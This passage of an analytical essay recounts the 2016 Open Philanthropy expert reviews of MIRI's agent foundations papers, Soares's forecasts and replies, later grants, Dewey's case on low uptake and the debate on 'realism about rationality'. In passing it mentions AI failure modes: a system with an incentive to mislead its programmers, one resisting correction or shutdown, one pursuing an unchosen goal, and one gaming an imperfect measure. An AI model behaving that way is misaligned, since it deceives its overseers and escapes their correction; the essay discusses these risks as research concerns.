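where D is the sum of all the delays. They then extend their approach to unbounded delays with an algorithm that skips rounds whose feedback takes too long. Delays like those in MIRI's coin environment would make the displayed bound useless. If the latest coin requires n predictions, they wait about n/2 steps each on average, so D is about n²/2 and its square root grows in proportion to n. The latest coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions, so the bound grows as fast as the number of predictions and allows the average regret to stay above zero forever.

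## The 2016 expert reviews of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and found its research unusually hard to evaluate. It asked four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers to read recent MIRI papers and answer set questions about them. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, predicted their opinions. The exercise is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether experts from neighbouring fields can understand agent foundations research.

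### How the reviews worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. Two were the papers on inductive coherence and unbounded delays, and a third was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The others were *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), about software that reasons about its own proofs, and *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional MIRI researcher would contribute and to avoid older work that might involve Paul Christiano, one of its own advisers.

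The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. All four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant. That paper draws its problems from machine learning, so the advisers already had their own approach. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers.

The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The papers on coherence and delays had two outside reviewers each, but the HOL paper had only one because few people had the right background. Logical induction had none because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI instead presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

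The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. The reviewers commented on a paper's novelty, soundness and clarity, estimated how long a competent person would need to produce something similar, and judged whether the paper improved understanding of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. Only the advisers judged whether it would make AI safer. They said whether MIRI had identified a real obstacle to safe AI, how far the paper helped to overcome it, and how the work compared with other safety research. The outside reviews are therefore the better evidence of how understandable the papers were.

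Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. They cover the papers on HOL, coherence and delays. One adviser did not give permission to publish, and Open Philanthropy left out the reviews of Kosoy's draft. The exercise was weaker as a test of how understandable the research was because the reviewers did not assess comparable papers from outside MIRI, and no outsider saw logical induction, the result that MIRI rated most highly.

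### "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL"

HOL is a system of higher-order logic for proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted software to be able to check its own updates in this way. For example, an operating system might be allowed to rewrite its own code but never to overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, it would check a proof that the new version will protect the file too. The new version must be able to approve its own successors in the same way, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

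Their solution uses axioms asserting that certain extremely large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. If a formula has a proof that assumes n of these cardinals, a system that assumes n + 1 can conclude that the formula is true. A program that assumes ten can therefore trust a successor that assumes nine, which can trust one that assumes eight, and so on.

The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support a tower of any chosen height in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it requires both programming skill and knowledge of metamathematics. The reviewer also found the paper "exceptionally well-written". But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and they did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL,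 which such a program would need.

The advisers were less enthusiastic about the paper's value for safety. One thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. The other called the paper a meaningful step forward but doubted that the obstacle was real, because they thought a reasoner could probably judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use. They rated the work about as promising as other safety proposals.

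The HOL paper shows that outsiders could judge MIRI's work accurately without a long introduction. It had some advantages over the other papers. Logicians had studied systems that reason about themselves since Turing, so the reviewer already saw the problem as worthwhile, and Kumar was a major contributor to HOL. The paper also contains almost nothing about AI, so the reviewer could value the result without accepting MIRI's reasons for wanting it.

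### "Inductive Coherence"

Both outside reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" understood what it was about, but neither was impressed. One explained the puzzle about distant digits of pi much as MIRI does, and the other found the paper clear and the theorems apparently correct.

The more critical reviewer was researching how to make decisions with limited computing power, and so had reason to be interested. This reviewer could not see why a reasoner should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next, or what a sentence's final probability would mean if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The reviewer also saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs.

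The reviewer also objected that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time and gives someone who has to act early no assurance that its current probability is any good. The reviewer suspected that no program could even decide whether an early probability was already close to its final value. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer described the researchers as smart but with "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was still quite enthusiastic about their general area of research.

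The second outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods do not. This reviewer also asked for an abstract that stated the main result precisely, and pointed to uncited work on proof complexity.

The adviser thought the paper was better written than most conference submissions but saw little value in it for safety. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if its uncertainty estimates are accurate, but an inductively coherent system may be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The adviser preferred research like the recent work on Q-learning, a method by which programs learn the value of actions from rewards. Q-learning systematically overestimates those values, and researchers had found a correction, double Q-learning, that improved the performance of neural networks.

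### The paper on unbounded delays

The paper on delays had the worst reviews. Its first outside reviewer said the proofs had gaps and did not establish the main result, but suspected they could be repaired with considerable effort.

The proof treats the difference between two forecasters' accumulated losses as a random walk and uses a standard inequality to limit how far the walk can stray. The inequality requires certain steps to average zero, given everything observed so far. In the paper's notation, "everything observed so far" depended on how many comparisons there would eventually be, so it could reveal something about later observations, and the average might then not be zero. The reviewer also found a random quantity in an inequality that holds only for numbers fixed in advance.

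The two outside reviewers disagreed about how new the work was. The first listed nine earlier publications on learning with delays and said MIRI had misdescribed one of them, a 2013 paper whose theorem already covers some delays that grow without limit. The second knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. Both thought the result was easy. The first estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the ideas and a month or two to write a correct proof. The second thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two, but described the main result as an algorithm that finishes in finite time, not as EvOp's convergence guarantee.

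The second reviewer also questioned the coin environment in which standard methods fail. Researchers who study random environments often define regret by expected loss. By this definition, a forecaster that always predicts 50% has no regret, because its expected loss is the lowest. MIRI instead calculated regret from the actual flips, which can make a forecaster that guessed luckily look best in hindsight. The reviewer thought the paper did not justify this choice well enough.

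The first reviewer's more basic complaint was that MIRI was studying how to reason with too little computing power, yet its solution allowed infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computation. The reviewer called this "rather intriguing if not self-defeating".

The adviser on this paper attached notes made while reading it, which show unusually directly how an expert tried to understand MIRI's work. The adviser guessed from the abstract that every case came from one fixed distribution, so a learner could wait for each answer before moving to the next case. The formal model suggested that some answers might never arrive, in which case this plan would fail. The adviser later realised that the cases were not independent draws, and remarked that "stochastic" usually implies independence in online learning.

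After working this out, the adviser thought the result was close to the known fact that a learner can cope with seeing cases in an unrepresentative order if one of its candidate models is correct. MIRI had proved a stronger form of convergence than usual, but the adviser could not tell from the paper why that mattered.

### Soares's replies

Soares answered 24 excerpts from the reviews one by one. His answers help separate objections that clearer writing could have prevented from those that would have remained.

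Some reviewers had misunderstood MIRI. One adviser thought that MIRI expected good reasoning to resemble logical proof. Soares replied that the systems he had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do, and that MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". Another adviser suggested that the problem might not arise for AI systems used as tools rather than as independent agents, which Soares attributed to miscommunication. The question about exponentially weighted averaging also reflected a misunderstanding, although readers of the paper had to check for themselves that the method fails.

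Notation caused less trouble. Unfamiliar terms slowed the adviser on the delays paper, who eventually followed the results. No reviewer gave notation as the main reason for a low opinion.

A bigger problem was that the papers did not explain their motivation, so reviewers had to guess at it. The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" found that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post about it explained its relevance to safety. In his replies, Soares explained that choosing an action can be seen as looking for one that scores highly on a function, which measures how good the world will be if the AI system takes that action. No system can calculate this function for every action, so an AI system needs a way to handle uncertainty about the results of calculations.

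Soares also gave the kind of example one reviewer had asked for. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these induction axioms as independent, so they give probability zero to all of them being true together and can't reason on the assumption that arithmetic holds. Soares agreed that the lack of natural examples was a weakness of the paper.

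Other differences were real disagreements, most of which Soares traced to two beliefs. He thought that aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning was much harder than the advisers believed, and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. He agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. Clearer writing would have made these disagreements easier to see, but it would not have settled them.

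Soares also accepted many of the criticisms. Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the delays paper, published clarifications that dealt with the complaint about later observations, but Soares did not mention the misplaced random quantity in his reply. He agreed with nearly all of the paper's second outside review, one of the harshest reviews. Poor communication therefore cannot explain most of the low technical marks. It may explain why reviewers overlooked the conflict between the two papers' methods, since they judged each paper separately.

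### Forecasts and outcomes

Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to forecast how many would be good, bad or "meh". The table gives Soares's forecasts for the outside reviewers. The last column is an interpretation of the reviewers' comments, because they did not grade the papers in these terms.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
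| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | two "meh" |
| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | two bad |
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | one good |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | very mixed, by Open Philanthropy's account |

MIRI said the reviews mostly matched the forecasts, which it described as low-confidence. If the reviews are read as in the table, the percentages did no better than guesswork. Such forecasts can be scored by adding up the squared errors for the three outcomes, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Soares's average over the five published outside reviews is 0.66, and giving each outcome a one-third chance would have scored 0.67. Five reviews are too few to support much of a conclusion, and counting one of the delays reviews as "meh" would improve his average to 0.57.

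He was better at predicting what reviewers would say. He expected most readers of the coherence paper to find it well written and correct but be unsure of its difficulty, purpose and applications. He also foresaw complaints that the delays paper ignored obvious simplifications from online learning. But he said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the delays result incorrect, and one reviewer came close. He expected most readers of the HOL paper not to understand it, and some to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem, but its only outside reviewer understood it well and praised it.

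Soares also forecast the advisers' opinions. He gave a 45% chance that they would think the coherence paper made good progress by MIRI's own standards, and a 15% chance that they would think the progress was bad. The adviser whose review was published thought that the paper did little to address MIRI's problem, even if the problem was real. Soares expected "bad" to be the most likely opinion of the results' importance for AI risk, and the advisers' ratings ranged from typical to less promising than usual.

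Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned Open Philanthropy beforehand not to look for difficult mathematics. In an email that Soares reproduces, he wrote that techniques useful for safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think them obvious. If he was right, a reviewer who judged results by how quickly a graduate student could reproduce them would undervalue MIRI's best ideas. But unimportant results can be easy too, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain how to distinguish them from important ones.

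### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as a notable exception. The advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would achieve substantially more in the same time.

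Open Philanthropy also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It gave MIRI $500,000 for one year and said it would probably renew the grant. It had decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything did not concern the papers. MIRI had publicised the problem of aligning AI with human values when few others were working on it, and the advisers agreed that this deserved some support. A grant would also increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk, and would compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own assessment. It noted that Christiano had thought about these topics longer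 than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It struggled to decide on a sum and thought a case could be made for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

MIRI called the criticisms reasonable and said it either agreed with them or would need a longer conversation to resolve the disagreement. It remained more confident than the reviewers about the papers on coherence and delays because they had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that if reviewers could not see these papers' importance, either the exposition was weak or the papers alone did not provide enough information to judge it.

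### Do experts need long conversations first?

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI's lack of tangible results since 2012, objected to this in a public exchange with Soares in October 2016. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, and Open Philanthropy had brought in outside experts. Lewis thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not producing much good research. He saw little chance of MIRI forming partnerships with the wider AI community if it could not persuade even Dewey. He also asked why MIRI had not submitted the papers that were best by academic standards.

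Soares replied that MIRI had spent over a decade on these problems and had reached views that depended on long chains of reasoning. He also blamed himself for much of the trouble with Dewey. Dewey kept asking what specific failure would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares tried to answer instead of explaining that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down what he had understood halfway through the process, they discovered many misunderstandings.

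Soares said that MIRI had offered the coherence and delays papers as a single result about the conflict between two methods. MIRI had also offered *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Soares had forecast a more than 40% chance that this paper would get a good outside review, higher than for any of the papers in the table.

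The published reviews support Lewis on the quality of individual results. Outside experts mostly summarised the papers correctly without speaking to MIRI, and Soares agreed with much of their criticism. The reviews give Soares some support on MIRI's reasons for doing the work. After talking to the other reviewers, the adviser on the delays paper added a new argument for studying logical uncertainty. A learner with a very large set of possible models is more likely to include a correct one, but it cannot do all the calculations and has to rely on shortcuts. A theory of logical uncertainty might show how far those shortcuts can be trusted. The adviser found this argument only partly convincing, and still rated the paper as either less promising than usual or having no special claim to relevance.

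### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's 2016 work on logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was generally regarded as an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

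Despite one favourable review, the balance of its advisers' opinions left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it now considered the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" much more robust. It said that it would not generally make such a grant on the basis of one review, and that it had also considered MIRI's history and outlook. By then it had made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

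The favourable review of logical induction shows that a leading machine-learning researcher could come to admire agent foundations work. Logical induction was a stronger result than the two papers that led to it, and it brought their ideas together in one place, so it is unclear whether the better result or the clearer presentation made the difference. It is also unclear how many of the researcher's peers would have agreed.

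Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. Lewis conceded, and the money went to MIRI. The new grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget and depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere (MIRI, *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, 2017). Open Philanthropy gave further support in 2019 and 2020. A committee set the amount of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements, while Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses stayed much the same (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

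## Whether low uptake reflects poor communication or limited relevance

In 2017, some months before Open Philanthropy's larger grant to MIRI, Daniel Dewey published an explanation of why so few AI researchers had taken up highly reliable agent design. He thought poor communication accounted for some of the neglect, but the research probably had limited relevance to the AI systems people would build. He gave rough probabilities for his claims and warned that some were very likely wrong, since colleagues and MIRI staff had already disputed many of them.

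### Dewey's argument

Dewey began with the best case for the research he could make from his conversations with MIRI. It held that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that at some point people may no longer be able to intervene. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed with much of this, including MIRI's complaint that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfying as descriptions of good reasoning. He doubted whether a better description would help anyone build a real system.

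Dewey called MIRI's approach "complete axiomatic". Researchers look for a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, and they choose axioms that seem desirable in themselves or have consequences that do. Dewey knew of no case in which someone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest examples in style, but he could find no application of either to real systems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

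He also saw reasons why the record might not improve. Practical approximations to an ideal reasoner might need too much computation or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive, although he had gathered no evidence on this. The concepts might also be a poor fit for real systems. In theory, someone could describe a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward, as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description might be useless for working out how the network operates or when it will fail.

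Dewey then compared the research with an alternative he called "learning to reason from humans", which drew heavily on Paul Christiano's writing. Designers would train a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or win human approval. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people endorse. It could also learn to notice unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. Dewey thought this approach suited existing AI research and did not require perfect imitation, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would object to being killed. If some deeper theory was missing, he expected at least some failures in earlier, weaker systems to give warning, though he accepted that certain failures might appear only in very capable ones.

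His probabilities refer to different claims.

| Dewey's credence | Claim |
|---|---|
| about 25% | Highly reliable agent design will apply to early advanced AI systems. |
| about 20% | If the research matured and people did little other alignment research, it would significantly help them build aligned AI by the time advanced AI was possible. |
| about 75% | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising. |
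| about 10% | Mature research would significantly help, given a reasonable amount of other alignment research. |

Dewey treated the last figure, 10%, as the one that should guide decisions. If other research had a 75% chance of making MIRI's work superfluous, whatever the work's own merits, the 20% would have fallen to 5%. A fall to only 10% means the work would still matter in half of the cases where it would have helped on its own. This is reasonable if the two approaches are linked, and Dewey did allow that a theory of logical uncertainty might be necessary for making learned reasoning reliable.

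Even at 10%, he wanted someone to fund the work. Few other funders would pay for it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether the research was more important than it looked. He was less keen to fund MIRI's expansion, because he thought most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants came from drawing more AI researchers into safety, and this research drew few of them.

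### Comparison cases

Low uptake is ambiguous evidence because researchers ignore both irrelevant work and work they cannot follow. MIRI also gave them other reasons to stay away by working outside universities and writing in an unfamiliar style. In 2016, Open Philanthropy said that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that it believed this had made some mainstream researchers dismissive of the whole problem of AI alignment and others reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI.

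To separate these causes, Dewey looked at other ideas MIRI had promoted, including corrigibility (an AI system not resisting correction or shutdown) and value specification (the problem of stating goals worth pursuing). Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on both, and its founder, Stuart Russell, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. If MIRI's reputation and style were enough to put people off, researchers should have avoided these topics too.

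The comparison controls for the institute but not for the subject. Outsiders could restate corrigibility as a small model of a person and a machine, in terms they already used. Logical uncertainty is harder to restate in this way. Corrigibility may therefore have spread because it was more relevant or because it was easier to translate.

Dewey's other comparison case, MIRI's work on decision theory, points the opposite way. He was "pretty sure" that this work was a very significant step forward in philosophy, based mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously, and partly on the absence of good objections. Yet few professional philosophers advocated it, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He accepted that the same could in principle have happened to highly reliable agent design among AI researchers.

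Dewey treated the decision theory and highly reliable agent design differently because close readers had judged them differently. The philosophers who had examined the decision theory admired it. Most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were unconvinced by highly reliable agent design, although they had examined it at length, understood why alignment mattered and were strong researchers by ordinary standards. Dewey called their assessment probably the biggest single influence on his view of the low uptake.

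### How much should low uptake count?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument depends on communication. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the research is relevant. If AI researchers understood it, relevant research would still have a 20% chance of low uptake, and irrelevant research a 95% chance. Let c be the probability that communication is so poor that uptake would be low in either case. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the research is relevant, given low uptake, is

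$$\frac{c+0.2(1-c)}{[c+0.2(1-c)]+[c+0.95(1-c)]}.$$

The last column of the table adds the opinion of close readers, assuming they would find relevant research unpromising 30% of the time and irrelevant research unpromising 90% of the time.

| Chance that communication alone prevents uptake | Probability of relevance after low uptake | Probability after close readers also find it unpromising |
|---|---|---|
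| 0% | 17% | 7% |
| 50% | 38% | 17% |
| 90% | 48% | 24% |

When communication is very likely to fail, low uptake lowers the probability that the work is good only from 50% to 48%. Unfavourable judgements from people who did understand the work still halve that probability. For decision theory, the same kind of assumptions give a higher probability. If close readers praise good work 70% of the time and poor work 10% of the time, their praise raises the probability from 48% to 87%.

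So Dewey's argument depends mainly on the advisers, and on whether they would have recognised relevant research. The 2016 reviews give some reason to doubt that they would, since some advisers misunderstood why MIRI wanted the theorems. If close readers would dismiss relevant research of this kind 60% of the time instead of 30%, the 24% in the last row becomes 38%. The advisers also discussed the papers together and had similar research tastes, so their opinions should count as fewer than four independent judgements.

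### Soares's replies

In a public reply to Dewey, Nate Soares accepted most of his summary of the case for the research but changed its emphasis. MIRI did not expect the code of an advanced AI system to be free of bugs or proven safe. A serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, or make it misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. The danger was that a careful team would notice the misalignment but be unable to correct it in a reasonable time.

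He worried about mistakes that look small early in a design and turn out to be very hard to undo. His example was the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies such text doesn't know in advance how much space it will need, and it can easily write past the space set aside for it. Attackers were still exploiting such errors decades later.

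The example shows that early choices can last, but it gives less support to the claim that foundational theory prevents bad ones. The designers of C had a theory of text, and the safer format was available to them. They did not foresee how much the choice would matter once attackers could send text to their programs.

On the missing precedents, Soares argued that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through trees of possible actions. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better examples of useful basic theory. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify and compare their methods, even when nobody can do the full calculation. A good model of reasoning under logical uncertainty might help similarly.

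This is a fair answer to the charge that ideal theories never help, since engineers do use Bayesian probability, which is a theory of ideal reasoning. It's a weaker answer to Dewey's narrower claim about complete descriptions of AI systems. Its examples are also limited to theories that succeeded, and nobody keeps a comparable list of elegant theories of reasoning that led nowhere.

A misunderstanding from the 2016 review also came up again when Dewey asked which failures the research was supposed to prevent. This time Soares named several, including a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers and a system whose objective matches the intended one only while the system is weak. He expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many such failures at once. That Dewey still had to ask is evidence of a communication problem, even if he was right about the research's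 relevance.

### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the delays paper, explained the connection more clearly. She distinguished a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand as an algorithm, from its subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers do not understand. In the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the search through possible moves and the training procedure are top-level reasoning, while whatever the neural network does to judge a position is subsystem reasoning.

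MIRI's concern, as Taylor reconstructed it, was about AI systems powerful enough to change the course of events decisively. Such systems will be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences. If AI development follows its usual path, nobody will know how to write this ability into a system's top level, so it will arise inside subsystems. It will probably come with a goal that nobody chose, and a powerful system pursuing such a goal would be catastrophic.

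Taylor saw several options. People could use only limited AI tools and do the planning themselves. They could hope that well-understood algorithms would continue to do most of the important reasoning, as she thought they did in AlphaGo. They could try to align a system whose planning is hidden in a subsystem, which she described as the main part of Christiano's programme. Or they could discover a simple core of good reasoning and build AI around it, which was the purpose of highly reliable agent design. She acknowledged that MIRI had not yet argued clearly for studying this core through its particular problems, and that it had chosen them mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly.

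Soares corrected one point in this account. He feared that designers could build a highly capable system without understanding good reasoning, and that it would then be much harder to align. He would have been less worried if he had thought they needed that understanding first.

In Taylor's distinction, the top level of a large language model, a network trained to predict text, is its architecture and training procedure, which are simple and well documented. Any planning the model does happens in its learned parameters, so MIRI was right to expect that important reasoning would end up where designers could not read it. But a theory of how to write good reasoning into the top level is of little direct use to people who do not write the reasoning. It could help them only if it also described what the network had learned.

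### Realism about rationality

Researchers disagree about whether any theory could do that. Richard Ngo named this disagreement in September 2018, and Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* notes that the participants have not agreed even on what they disagree about. Ngo compared intelligence to momentum and to evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings.

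Ngo used "realism about rationality" for the view that reasoning is more like momentum than like fitness. Someone who holds this view will find it natural to look for an ideal decision theory, or for the objectively right degree of confidence in a claim, given the evidence and limited computing power. Ngo doubted the view and traced much of his scepticism about agent foundations to this doubt. He argued that human and animal intelligence is messy, and that neural networks, the closest copies anyone had built, are messy too.

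Abram Demski of MIRI denied that his work depended on realism. He thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this was no reason to give up on a theory of it. Evolutionary theory explains a great deal about living things, even though biologists can't calculate an organism's fitness from first principles. Rice and Manheim quote him as saying he does not believe in a true rationality "out there in the world". He works on agent foundations because he is still confused about agency, and AI safety seems fairly hopeless to him while that confusion lasts.

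Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that an imprecise theory can support conclusions only about things close to it. For example, evolution explains in one step why overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria. A search engine, by contrast, rests on many layers, from logic gates through machine code to programming languages. Engineers can stack these layers because each one behaves almost exactly as specified, so a programmer adding two numbers doesn't need to think about circuits. Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain imprecise and thought real AI systems were at least two layers away from them. Work on machine-learning safety may be just as imprecise, but he was more hopeful about it because it concerns existing systems directly.

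Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that people do build on imprecise theories. Managers run companies using rough ideas about organisation, and theories of individual liberty shaped the constitutions of working states. Layers can also tolerate errors below them, as a computer does when a few transistors fail. Shah answered that companies and constitutions were only one layer above the theories behind them. Filan conceded that neither would meet the standard of reliability that MIRI demanded of advanced AI.

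Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft on optimal predictors was one of the five results in the 2016 review (under the name Vadim Kosoy), gave the most detailed account of how a general theory might be useful. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require, shows which guarantees are possible and under what conditions, even though it doesn't give an engineer the best algorithm for a task. Kosoy expected a theory of intelligence to do the same for AI. It might be especially useful for safety, because Kosoy thought the danger came from a very general property of optimisation. Whatever hardware or algorithm it uses, a system that strongly optimises an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to find cases where a high score doesn't match what they want.

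Demski's review of the debate led Ngo to restate his position in 2020. Ngo now thought the dispute was mainly about how much the limiting case of perfect intelligence could reveal about actual AI systems. He suggested that perfect rationality could be like "perfect fitness", which may not mean anything even though fitness is a sound concept. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that logical induction had moved away from perfect rationality, because it describes a reasoner that never finishes its calculations and keeps improving. Some of the criticism therefore applied more to AIXI than to MIRI's later work.

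In 2025 Ngo reported that he had changed his mind dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. Ngo's reversal shows that an informed critic can come to accept the view, but it doesn't answer Shah's objection, since principles that hold at every scale could still be too imprecise to build on.

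### Four arguments and what each requires

Part of the confusion arose because critics and defenders were often discussing different claims. Rice and Manheim distinguish four cases that need different kinds of theory and are therefore open to different objections.

| Case for the research | What it needs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Some useful understanding | Any insight relevant to safety | The insight might also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
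| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, not necessarily exact ones | Imprecise concepts may not reach real systems, and other research also clarifies concepts |
| Building one safe system | An exact theory and a way to build from it | No exact theory may exist, or applying it may cost too much |
| Predicting any system | An exact theory that covers systems nobody designed by hand | The same objections as to building |

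Rice and Manheim put the last two cases in logical notation, where P(x) means that people can understand and predict how AI system x will act. The case for building requires P(x) to be true for at least one system (∃x P(x)), and the case for prediction requires it to be true for every system (∀x P(x)).

They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the prediction case, though Dewey and other critics seemed to ascribe it to MIRI. Its clearest supporter was John Wentworth, an independent researcher, who compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate a gas's behaviour from the quantum mechanics of its particles, but they need a theory of temperature and pressure to predict anything of interest. A theory of agency might likewise help researchers predict the behaviour of a network, which is still obscure even when all its parameters are known.

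The three stronger cases all assume that AI safety matters and that research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed without help from agent foundations. Someone can accept everything MIRI says about agency and still reject the second assumption, as Dewey did. Better writing from MIRI would not have changed that, because the disagreement was about other people's research on machine-learning safety.

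How AI develops also affects some of these cases more than others. If the first advanced systems are trained networks, a theory for building a different kind of system helps only if developers agree to switch. The prediction case would still apply in full, but it requires the most from the theory. The deconfusion case is somewhere in between, because its concepts could guide people who study networks if someone translates them.

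### The 20-year condition

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about how valuable agent foundations might be. But Open Philanthropy reported a "strong consensus" that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

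Half of that period has now passed. The advisers seem to have been right about the method so far, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are all trained networks. People still disagree about whether AI will become transformative by 2036, but agent foundations researchers can no longer count on it being far off or on it being built by a different method. By 2024, MIRI's own leaders had come to doubt that significant results would arrive in time.

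Some defenders reply that today's systems are the wrong ones to study. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says he runs no experiments on existing models because he wants to understand powerful agents, and current models do not display the phenomenon. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and creating one to study it would be too dangerous. He also believes that he already has enough information about agents from ordinary life but does not yet understand it.

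*Agent foundations* compares this with the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. It also mentions the nuclear physicists who got their first reactions and detonations mostly right, but they are a poor match because they had years of laboratory measurements to rely on. The theory of computation is a better match, though commenters disputed Altair's claim that Turing was trying to build better computers. They said his 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair replied that he was not very confident about the history.

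An anonymous critic argued that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like and easy to observe. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, the critic reasoned, it is unlikely to have any for the first dangerous AI systems, which will probably be messy too. The critic added that people remember the rare pieces of pure mathematics that became useful and forget the rest. Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that abstract thinking by Galileo, Einstein and others accounts for a large share of scientific progress.

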